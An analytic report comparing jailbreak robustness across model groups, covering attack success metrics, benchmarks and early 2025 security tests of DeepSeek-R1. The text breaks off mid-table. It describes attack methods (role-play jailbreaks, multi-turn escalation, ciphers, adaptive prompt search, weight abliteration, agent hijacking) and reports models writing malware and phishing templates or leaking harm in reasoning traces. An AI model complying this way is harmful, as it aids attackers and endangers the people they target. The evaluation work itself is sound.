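# Jailbreak robustness of closed Western, open-weight and Chinese frontier models

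## What is compared and how jailbreak robustness is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon, working malware or a batch of harassing messages. The input may be an invented pretext, an encoded version of the request, or a long conversation that gradually leads up to it. Jailbreak robustness is a model's tendency to keep refusing despite such attempts.

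Since January 2025, companies, academics and government institutes have measured jailbreak robustness on many leading models and found very large differences. In one early automated test, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, complied with every harmful prompt. A model's score depends on whether outsiders can download it, which filters stood between the tester and the model, and how hard the tester tried. The differences may also partly reflect where developers are based and how much each spent on making its model hard to abuse.

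### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text but does not reliably teach it to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards by fine-tuning the model on example conversations and graded answers until it recognises harmful requests and turns them down. A model that refuses a plainly worded request may still comply when the same request is disguised. Robustness training refers more narrowly to training meant to keep a model refusing under attack as well as when asked plainly.

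In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral while an automated attack program ran against it. The program kept revising a pool of 180 prompts to suit the current state of the model, and each training step made harmful answers less likely and refusals more likely. The run took only 16 hours on one machine with eight GPUs. Against the same class of attack, which optimises prompts using the model's own gradients, the finished model complied 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike the one used in training. The model also scored 6.0 on a test of general conversation, while a comparable model scored 6.5.

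This refusal behaviour is a model-level safeguard, meaning that it is part of the model's weights, the numerical parameters set by training. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitors that a provider runs around the model. Adding a filter can change a test result a great deal even though the model stays the same. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences that includes its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a screening classifier called LlamaGuard around Mistral 7B. The classifier removed more than 99% of the successes of one attack but only 21% of the successes of another, which spread its request over several turns of conversation.

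A model's downloaded weights include its model-level safeguards but not the provider's filters. Anyone with the weights can also edit them to remove the model's tendency to refuse, a procedure known as abliteration.

### Country and openness are separate properties

"Closed Western", "open-weight" and "Chinese" sound like three classes of one thing, but the labels mix the developer's country with the availability of the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and keeps "open source" for releases that add the training data and code. Claude and GPT are neither, since users reach them only through an API, the interface over which a provider sells access to its model. Crossing the two properties gives four groups:

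| Developer's country | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Europe | Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) | gpt-oss (OpenAI), Llama (Meta), Mistral's open models, Ergo (Amazon) |
| China | Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | DeepSeek, Kimi (Moonshot AI), GLM (Zhipu), open Qwen models (Alibaba) |

Claude and DeepSeek differ in both country and openness, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two. Comparing gpt-oss with Kimi would hold openness fixed, and comparing Qwen4-Max with an open Qwen model would hold both country and developer fixed.

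The closed Chinese group is small, but it includes Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). A model can also change groups. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 only through its API and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Anyone who tested it in the last week of October was testing a closed model, along with any filters Moonshot ran.

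Chinese open-weight models deserve particular attention now because they are nearly as capable as the best closed models and American companies use them widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a composite capability index. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

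The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House Select Committee on China, found that American firms choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with the leading American systems. The report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The report argues for barring Chinese models from federal contract work, which both committee chairmen want, but the usage figures come from the companies. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026).

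Self-hosting of this kind greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. It also leaves out any filters Alibaba runs on its own service, so resistance to jailbreaks has to come from the weights or from safeguards the American company adds.

### Attack success rate and HarmBench

The usual measure of robustness is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtained a compliant answer. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour *y*, an attack *g* and a target model *f*:

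ASR(*y*, *g*, *f*) = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *y*)

Here *x₁* to *x_N* are the prompts the attack produces, *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's answer to prompt *xᵢ*, and *c* is a grader that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Most studies report a single percentage, averaged over many behaviours, and a lower percentage means a more robust model. Xu and colleagues specify that the grader should compare the answer with the original harmful request, not the disguised prompt, because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys they reviewed, 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone.

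HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in February 2024, is a common source of harmful requests for these tests. It contains 400 text requests and another 110 that come with an image. Of the text requests, 200 are short and self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted text, and 100 are "contextual", meaning that they refer to a supplied passage. The subjects include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. HarmBench includes contextual requests because a chatbot adds little danger when a search engine would do as well. One of the researchers spent ten minutes searching the web for each of 20 requests from three datasets, and found answers for about half of the sample from each of two older datasets and for none of HarmBench's contextual requests.

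To decide what counted as harmful, Mazeika and colleagues started from the acceptable-use policies of four American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. This could matter for requests involving copyright or political misinformation, because a developer elsewhere may have trained its model to refuse different things. It hardly matters for requests about nerve agents, which any developer would want its model to refuse.

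In their first large trial, Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked on every model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. Within a family of models from one developer, robustness did not increase with size between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but it differed substantially between families. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size. This finding is the best general reason to think that a model's ASR is evidence of how its developer trained it.

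### Choices that move a score

A public jailbreak is an attack already published online that a tester reuses unchanged. An adaptive attack is one that the tester revises in response to the target model's answers. Success rates for the two can differ greatly. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which covers a related problem: an attacker hides malicious instructions in data that an AI agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back from development. A low attack success rate against public attacks may therefore mean only that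 the developer had already dealt with those attacks.

Which model is more robust can also depend on the class of attack. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, an attack that mutates ready-made prompt templates succeeded 1% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. An attack built on human-designed manipulation succeeded 79.5% of the time against Claude and 27% against Gemini.

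Studies also differ over what counts as compliance. HarmBench counts an attempt as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code, for example, does not work. This separates willingness from competence, which is right for a study of refusal, but it makes ASR a poor measure of danger because a weak model can have a high ASR and produce mostly useless answers. For copyright requests, HarmBench applies a stricter rule that requires the protected text to appear in the output. ASR on these requests is higher for the largest models, probably because the small ones cannot reproduce the text.

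A program, or less often a person, then grades thousands of answers. Earlier studies often searched the answers for set phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that with such graders, changing the permitted answer length could change the ASR by up to 30%, so they fixed the length at 512 tokens (word fragments) and trained their own grader. Xu and colleagues compared several automated graders with human labels. The best, a panel of model instances that assess an answer from different angles, came within 0.34 percentage points of the human ASR, while a single model answering yes or no was off by 11.66 points. Typical mistakes were treating an opening such as "sure" as compliance and misjudging harmful content inside a fictional scene. Errors of that size can change the ranking of models with similar scores, but they cannot account for a gap of 80 points.

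Finally, results can depend on how the tester accesses the model. A test through a provider's API measures the weights plus any filters the provider runs, while a test on a self-hosted copy measures the weights plus whatever the tester adds. If a study queries Claude through Anthropic's API and runs DeepSeek from downloaded weights, filters may explain part of the difference between them.

### Repeated attempts

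Many benchmarks count one attempt per request, but an attacker can usually try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1−*p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−*p*)^*k*

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95^20) and more than a 99% chance in 100. Two studies of the same model could therefore report success rates of 5% and 64% if one measures single attempts and the other allows 20. To keep the attacker's overall chance at 5% over 20 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the chance per attempt to about 0.26%.

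Independence is a strong assumption, though, and it fails in CAISI's data. Its testers tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, whereas the formula with *p* = 0.57 predicts practically 100%. Differences between tasks could explain the gap. In an invented example that reproduces CAISI's averages, an attack works 71% of the time on four tasks and never on the fifth, so further attempts would not raise the average above 80%. In general, when requests differ in difficulty, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the average success after *k* attempts.

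Results also depend on how the model generates text. HarmBench has models always choose the most likely next token, so an attacker who repeats a prompt gets the same answer. Commercial services normally let the output vary.

### One set of results, sorted by country and openness

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks, using HarmBench requests, against ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Sorted into the four groups, their average ASRs look like this:

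| Developer's country | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Europe | o1-mini 16.8%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 23.2%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 23.6%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 59.2% | Llama 3 8B 41.6%, Mistral 7B 61.9% |
| China | Qwen2.5-Max 35.1% | Qwen2.5 7B 56.6%, DeepSeek-V3 61.6%, Qwen3 235B 61.8% |

None of these models is current. In this sample, openness and age both predict the score better than country does. Mistral 7B did no better than DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's closed model did much better than either of its open ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed American model from 2023, scored about as badly as the Chinese open-weight models. HarmBench had been public for a year or more when the newest of the ten came out, so developers could have trained on it. Xu and colleagues ran two checks for this and concluded that such training could not by itself explain the newer models' gains.

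The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. Both Western open-weight models are small and date from before 2025, so they are poor comparisons for DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3 235B. Xu and colleagues could reach the closed models only through APIs, so those models' low scores include the effect of any API filters. They also excluded attackers who fine-tune the model or write the beginning of its answer, though anyone who has downloaded the weights can do both.

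## Automated tests of DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of working before its final answer. It came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Within two weeks, several security companies had published jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models, and academic studies followed. Newer versions have since replaced every model in these tests. The results still deserve a close look because the press widely reported a 100% attack success rate for R1, which supports a narrower conclusion than the headlines suggested.

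### The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test

On 31 January 2025, Cisco published a test that its AI security researchers had run with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly drew 50 of HarmBench's 400 text requests and used an automatic jailbreaking algorithm to try each one on R1 and five other models. A request counted towards the ASR if the algorithm found a jailbreak for it. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks. The whole assessment cost less than $50, or under a dollar per request.

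All the models ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. HarmBench uses the same setting. Temperature 0 does not in itself make a model more likely to refuse. Cisco called it the most conservative setting, and ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* wrongly took that to mean that the models were following their safety rules as strictly as possible.

The table gives the results, with the number of requests that each percentage implies and a 95% confidence interval calculated from that number.

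| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Requests broken, of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | Open | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | United States | Open | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | United States | Closed | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | United States | Closed | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | United States | Closed | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
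| o1-preview (OpenAI) | United States | Closed | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Press reports disagree about Claude's ASR. ITPro gave 26%, while Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36%. The higher figure is almost certainly right. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reported that every model apart from R1 and o1 scored between 36% and 96%. ITPro's own breakdown also fits 36%. It gave Claude an ASR of 87.5% on cybercrime and about 26% on everything else, which would match seven of eight cybercrime requests and 11 of the other 42, or 18 out of 50 in total. These counts also suggest that the scores for single categories are based on very few requests.

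DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 did much worse than other models on HarmBench and links this to questions about intellectual property. Copyright cannot explain Cisco's result, though, because R1 complied with every request in every category sampled.

### What fifty requests can establish

The attack succeeded on all 50 requests in the sample, but this result is compatible with R1 resisting it on up to about 7% of such requests. If an attack of this kind breaks a share *p* of all such requests, the chance that it breaks 50 out of 50 is *p*^50. That chance falls to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for the lower end of a 95% interval, when *p* is about 0.93.

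R1 and Llama 3.1 are statistically indistinguishable. The algorithm failed only twice across the two models, both times on Llama, and if they were equally vulnerable, both failures would be on the same model about half the time. The difference between R1 and GPT-4o is clearer, although their intervals overlap slightly. All seven failures across those two models were on GPT-4o, and a split that uneven would occur in about one in 80 tests of equally vulnerable models. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be due to chance.

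These intervals account only for the random sampling of requests, not for the choice of attack or the number of attempts. Cisco compared its algorithm with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), an earlier method by its researchers that grows a tree of candidate prompts and discards the weak ones, but the post does not give the number of prompts tried per request. Since repeated attempts raise the ASR, a score of 100% does not mean that R1 complied with nearly every prompt. Because 100% is also the maximum score, the test could not have shown R1 to be much weaker than Llama even if it was.

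The results give little support to a simple contrast between Chinese and Western models. The Chinese and American open-weight models scored within four points of each other. Among the closed American models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 50 points apart, and GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from OpenAI, were 60 points apart. The sample included only one Chinese model, so the test cannot estimate the effect of country. It also cannot separate the effect of a model's weights from that of outside filters. Cisco credited o1's result to "model guardrails", which could mean trained refusals or outside filters, and did not say whether it tested R1 through DeepSeek's service or on a private copy.

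### Tests by other security companies

Enkrypt AI, which sells security software for AI systems, reported lower figures for R1 in its *Red Teaming Report* (2025). It embedded harmful requests in stories and also used an adaptive attack. It obtained harmful content in 45% of tests and insecure or malicious code in 78%. The figure was 13% for questions on chemical, biological and cybersecurity threats. The report gives no sample sizes, so readers cannot calculate confidence intervals.

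Enkrypt AI's headline finding was that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful content. R1's rate was 45%, which implies about 4% for o1. R1 was 6 times as likely as Claude 3 Opus to produce such content, and 2.5 times as likely as GPT-4o. On insecure code, R1 was only 1.25 times as vulnerable as GPT-4o, which implies a rate of about 62% for GPT-4o, compared with roughly 17% for o1. As in Cisco's test, GPT-4o was much closer to R1 than to OpenAI's reasoning model.

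Enkrypt AI also seems to count attacks as successful too readily. Its *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025) describes one answer as a persuasive recruitment blog for terrorist organisations, but the answer printed in the full report is an overview of how such groups recruit and offers "insights to counteract their influence". The report's chemical example explains how sulfur mustard reacts with DNA, not how to make it. If these examples are typical, the 45% and 13% include some answers that many developers would allow.

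The cyber-intelligence company KELA published the earliest of these tests on 27 January in *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025). KELA tried public jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. These had worked on GPT-3.5 in early 2023, and KELA says OpenAI had since patched GPT-4 and GPT-4o against the original wording of the best-known one. R1 complied and wrote data-stealing malware, among other things. KELA ran the tests on DeepSeek's own chat service, using its search and reasoning features, so any filters on that service did not stop the attacks.

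KELA's evidence consists of selected examples without success rates, and its article ends by offering a trial of the company's testing product. R1's compliance was not always useful either. When asked for private details of OpenAI employees, it produced a table that KELA itself judged to be false. Old public jailbreaks are still a revealing test, because a developer can find them as easily as an attacker can. Either DeepSeek had not trained R1 against them or the training had not worked. *Security Stress Test* later reported a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded.

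In *Recent Jailbreaks Demonstrate Emerging Threat to DeepSeek*, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports success with three techniques that spread a request over several turns of conversation. The attacks worked on subjects ranging from keyloggers to incendiary devices. The model refused a plain request for a phishing email but later produced a phishing template under attack.

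Unit 42 gave no success rates and tested no other developer's models. Its published examples came from a distilled model, a smaller one that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's output, rather than from R1 itself. Unit 42 assumed that the web-hosted versions would behave the same way. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) nevertheless reported the finding as one about R1 and V3, the general-purpose model on which DeepSeek built R1.

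The same article covers a benchmark from the security firm WithSecure for prompt injection, which is the technique behind agent hijacking and is distinct from jailbreaking. The attacks succeeded 77% of the time against R1, again far more often than against o1-preview (27%). Adding protective rules and markers around the data reduced the rates to 55% for R1 and zero for o1-preview.

### Seven attacks on the distilled models

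In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), Wu, Li and Ni of Queen's University in Canada ran seven attack methods from HarmBench against five distilled DeepSeek models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took the figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the original HarmBench paper. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with two of the OpenAI models.

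| Attack method | DeepSeek distilled 14B | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, no disguise | 41.6% | 22.2% | 9.7% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2% | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| Prompts written by another model in one go | 33.2% | 24.4% | 12.7% |
| Persuasion techniques | 17.2% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Optimised strings of text | 36.2% | 38.6% | 22.3% |
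| Repeated rewriting by another model | 34.4% | 47.8% | 33.8% |
| Tree search over prompts (TAP) | 50.0% | 63.0% | 57.7% |

The difference between DeepSeek's model and GPT-4 Turbo is largest for plain requests and for jailbreaks written by people. It disappears when another model rewrites the prompt repeatedly, and under tree search GPT-4 Turbo does slightly worse. These last two attacks are the ones most like Cisco's algorithm. A ranking based only on Cisco's kind of attack may therefore not show large differences in how models handle cruder attempts, which need less skill and are probably more common.

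In Wu and colleagues' results, tree search succeeded against DeepSeek's models between 37% and 53% of the time, although they write that it often succeeded less than 1% of the time. They attribute this low rate to the mixture-of-experts design, in which each input passes through only part of the network, but the distilled models are conventional dense models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about R1, since some of what it measured comes from Alibaba's and Meta's training.

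On average, the seven attacks succeeded 36% of the time against the 14B model, 34% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% against GPT-4 Turbo. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested R1 itself and found that it gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, and that GPT-3.5 was the only OpenAI model that seemed less safe than R1, though nobody had checked the GPT-3.5 answers by hand. KELA also succeeded with jailbreaks from the GPT-3.5 period. Together these tests suggest that DeepSeek's models of early 2025 were about as robust as OpenAI's had been two years earlier.

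### Harm in R1's reasoning traces

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made the most informative comparison of this period, because it tested R1 alongside closely related models. It compared R1 with V3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 on R1's output. GPT-4o graded the answers, and on most of the tests an answer counted as unsafe if it gave any information that helped the malicious request. The table gives the share of unsafe answers, so lower is better.

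| Test | V3 | R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | R1-70B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, 5,694 on many subjects | 61.2% | 48.4% | 47.1% | 54.0% | 29.9% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks, 377 | 85.4% | 92.6% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 19.1% |
| Misuse of a code-running tool, 500 | 17.8% | 50.4% | 29.6% | 56.8% | 4.6% |
| Jailbreak prompts, 810 | 84.6% | 73.9% | 82.1% | 74.6% | 56.6% |

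R1 was the most robust of the four open-weight models tested against a fixed set of 810 jailbreak prompts. Its lead over Meta's Llama 3.3 is unlikely to be due to chance, given the sample size. OpenAI's o3-mini was 17 points more robust than R1 but still failed more than half the time. Cisco had found a gap of 74 points between R1 and o1-preview. R1 and o3-mini differed most on undisguised requests for help with cyberattacks, where R1's main weakness was its failure to refuse.

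Zhou and colleagues also graded R1's reasoning separately from its final answers and found the reasoning less safe on all four tests. With the jailbreak prompts, 33.2% of final answers were safe, compared with 18.9% of reasoning traces. (The 73.9% in the table implies that 26% of answers were safe, so the paper's own figures differ slightly.) In the worst cases, the trace contained material useful for causing harm even though the final answer refused. In milder cases, the trace shifted to a safer version of the task but included some relevant general information.

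Users can read R1's reasoning trace, whereas OpenAI hid o1-preview's, so grading only final answers makes R1 look safer than it was. When R1 failed, its reasoning sometimes mentioned a danger but continued anyway, sometimes concluded that the request was acceptable because of how it was disguised, and sometimes never mentioned safety.

When R1 did comply, its answers were also more useful to an attacker than V3's. In simulated phishing conversations, an automated grader scored R1's manipulation skills at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. An ASR misses this difference because it counts every compliant answer equally. Two of the paper's authors worked at Cisco Research and a Cisco award partly funded the project, so the paper is not fully independent of the company that reported the 100% figure. Still, its jailbreak results qualify that figure more than any other early test does.

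### Cisco's explanation

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which it checks its own working; and distillation. This is plausible because fine-tuning a model for one purpose can weaken refusals it learned earlier, and rewarding only correct answers does nothing to preserve them.

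Cisco's test cannot show whether DeepSeek's training methods caused R1's poor result. R1 differed from the other five models in its developer, data, size and budget as well as its training methods, and any of these could have produced the result. A proper test would compare models that differ only in the suspected method. Cisco's results also fit that explanation poorly. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1-preview to reason too, yet it was the most robust model in the sample. Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. Cisco says DeepSeek used distillation to make smaller models from the large one, so distillation could not have damaged R1. ITPro noted at the time that no direct evidence linked DeepSeek's training techniques to the test result.

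Cisco also had a commercial interest in the result. The post recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails, and the test used a method similar to the one in AI Defense, a Cisco security product. This interest is a reason to separate the counts from the explanation and sales advice that came with them, though not to doubt the counts themselves.

Comparisons between R1 and V3 are better evidence because the two share a base model, but the results are mixed. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3. Zhou and colleagues found R1 less safe than V3 on both of their cybersecurity tests, but safer on general harmful requests and jailbreaks. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) covers later versions of both models, using 96 jailbreak prompts that succeeded 66.7% of the time against the March 2025 version of V3 and 39.6% against the May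 version of R1. DeepSeek may have added safety training between the two, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference. For the next model, V3.1, the success rate was 34.4% with reasoning off and 25.0% with it on, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Distillation more clearly reduced safety, though not on every kind of test. R1-70B gave more unsafe answers than Llama 3.3 on every plain-request test that Zhou and colleagues ran, which suggests that fine-tuning on R1's output had undone some of Meta's safety training. Yet it resisted jailbreak prompts better than Llama 3.3 did, perhaps because a model that reasons first can recognize a disguised harmful request. A later Cisco test of 15 closed models is consistent with that explanation: the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 points lower with reasoning switched on.

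Reasoning training does not reliably make a model easier to jailbreak. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* suggests a simpler explanation for R1's weakness, that DeepSeek never gave it extensive safety training. This would explain Cisco's result even if reinforcement learning did not weaken R1's safety, but none of these tests can show whether a small budget was the reason.

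## Benchmarks that rank many models at once

The early tests of R1 compared it with a handful of other models. Larger benchmarks test dozens of models with the same procedure, so they can show whether Chinese models, or open-weight models, score alike as a group. Neither group generally does. Scores differ widely among developers in the same country, and often between one developer's older and newer models.

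### Success rates and effort

In its *LLM Robustness Leaderboard v1* (2025), the testing company PRISM Eval reported that its automated attacks had a 100% success rate against 37 of 41 models. Success rate therefore doesn't distinguish those 37 models from one another, but the number of attempts needed varied more than 300-fold between models.

Success rates stop separating models once the attacker has enough attempts. Suppose each attempt works 30% of the time against a weak model and 0.1% of the time against a strong one, independently of earlier attempts. An attacker would need about 3 attempts on average to break the weak model and 1,000 to break the strong one, but with 5,000 attempts per request would break more than 99% of requests on both. The difference in attempts still matters because a provider can notice and ban an account that sends a thousand harmful prompts.

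Repeating a plainly worded harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 such requests to Llama 2 7B, an old Meta model. It gave no harmful answers when asked once. When it was asked 100 times at an ordinary temperature of 0.8, the stricter of their graders judged at least one answer harmful for half of the requests. Some of those may be grading errors, since one mistake in 100 answers is enough to count a request as answered harmfully.

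The effort needed to jailbreak a model can also be measured in dollars. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost varies more than a hundredfold across four models. Most large benchmarks are narrower and measure only how a model responds to a fixed set of prompts sent once.

### FORTRESS

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, built *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) to benchmark models on risks to national security and public safety. Its 500 public prompts cover weapons, political violence and crime. Experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to test them, wrote the prompts in March and April 2025 after probing several frontier models.

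Each prompt comes with four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer, such as whether it names specific chemicals. Three language models vote on each question. The risk score is the average percentage of questions that get a majority "yes", so it reflects how much harmful detail the answers contain, not the attack success rate. Each prompt also has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, and the over-refusal score is the percentage of these that a model declines.

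Scale AI's *Fortress* listed both scores for 26 models in September 2025. The table averages them by model group, and lower is better in both columns.

| Model group | Weights | Models | Mean risk score (range) | Mean over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o-series (reasoning models) | Closed | 4 | 21.7 (16–30) | 5.8% |
| Anthropic Claude | Closed | 7 | 25.2 (13–38) | 7.6% |
| Meta Llama | Open | 4 | 37.4 (21–45) | 3.6% |
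| OpenAI GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Closed | 4 | 51.9 (47–59) | 2.1% |
| Google Gemini | Closed | 4 | 55.3 (51–62) | 2.6% |
| Mistral Mixtral 8x22B | Open | 1 | 56.1 | 2.8% |
| Alibaba Qwen 2.5 72B | Open | 1 | 56.4 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Neither a model's openness nor its country of origin predicts its score well. Meta's open models scored better than Google's closed ones, OpenAI's two product lines were 30 points apart, and Alibaba's model did about as well as Mistral's. Only R1 stands out, scoring almost 13 points worse than the next-worst model. The red-teamers had not used R1 when they devised the prompts, and prompts tend to work best against the models they were developed on, so the selection of prompts should, if anything, have helped R1.

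Some of the differences reflect general caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 13.0, but refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while R1 refused almost none. A model can still be robust without being this cautious. Claude 4 Opus with reasoning switched on scored 24.8 for risk and refused only 1.9% of harmless prompts.

Llama 3.1 405B did far better in FORTRESS than in Cisco's test, where it was almost as easy to break as R1. In FORTRESS, it had the fifth-lowest risk score of the 26 models, 54 points below R1. The most likely explanation is that Llama resists a single attempt well but is vulnerable to a search through many prompts. Cisco's algorithm searched for a prompt that worked on each request, while FORTRESS sends one prompt that somebody wrote in advance.

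By late 2026 the gap between the leading Chinese and American models on Scale AI's *Fortress* had nearly closed. The current version gives risk scores of 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2, 18.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 19.5 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 21.3 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, give or take about two points. In the 2025 table, R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 61 points apart.

Part of this improvement may be specific to the benchmark. The public prompts have been available since mid-2025, and developers can train on them, although Scale AI also uses about 500 private ones. Provider filters also affect the scores. When a filter blocks a harmful prompt, Scale AI counts the answer as zero risk, but when it blocks a harmless one, Scale AI does not count that as a refusal. An aggressive filter therefore lowers a model's risk score without raising its refusal score.

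Two benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project give further evidence that a closed American model can rank below Chinese ones. On the HarmBench part of HELM's safety tests, where 1 is the safest score, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists GPT-5 at 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.65, R1 at 0.47 and xAI's Grok 4 at 0.40. On AIR-Bench, which draws its risk categories from regulations and company policies, the institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists Alibaba's Qwen3 235B at 0.79, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.74, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air at 0.55, R1 at 0.48 and Grok 4 at 0.40. The three Chinese models' AIR-Bench scores differed by as much as 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

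### aiXamine's three attack sets

The most surprising result for a Chinese developer comes from the Qatar Computing Research Institute. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models, covering safety, security and privacy. Three of the tests use jailbreaks, all built on requests from AdvBench, a public dataset from 2023:

- **Jailbroken** applies ten kinds of fixed prompt. Some set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, while others put the request in a form that safety training probably did not cover.
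- **Cipher** encodes the request, for example with a substitution cipher, to see whether a model refuses harmful content that is not in ordinary text. A model too weak to decode the message will also score well.
- **PAIR** uses another language model as the attacker, which keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers. It is the only adaptive attack of the three.

The table gives the percentage of safe answers, so higher is better. The last column gives the percentage of requests answered on OR-Bench, a set of 1,319 harmless requests that look dangerous.

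| Model tested | Country, weights | PAIR | Jailbroken | Cipher | Average | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | China, open | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 43.2 |
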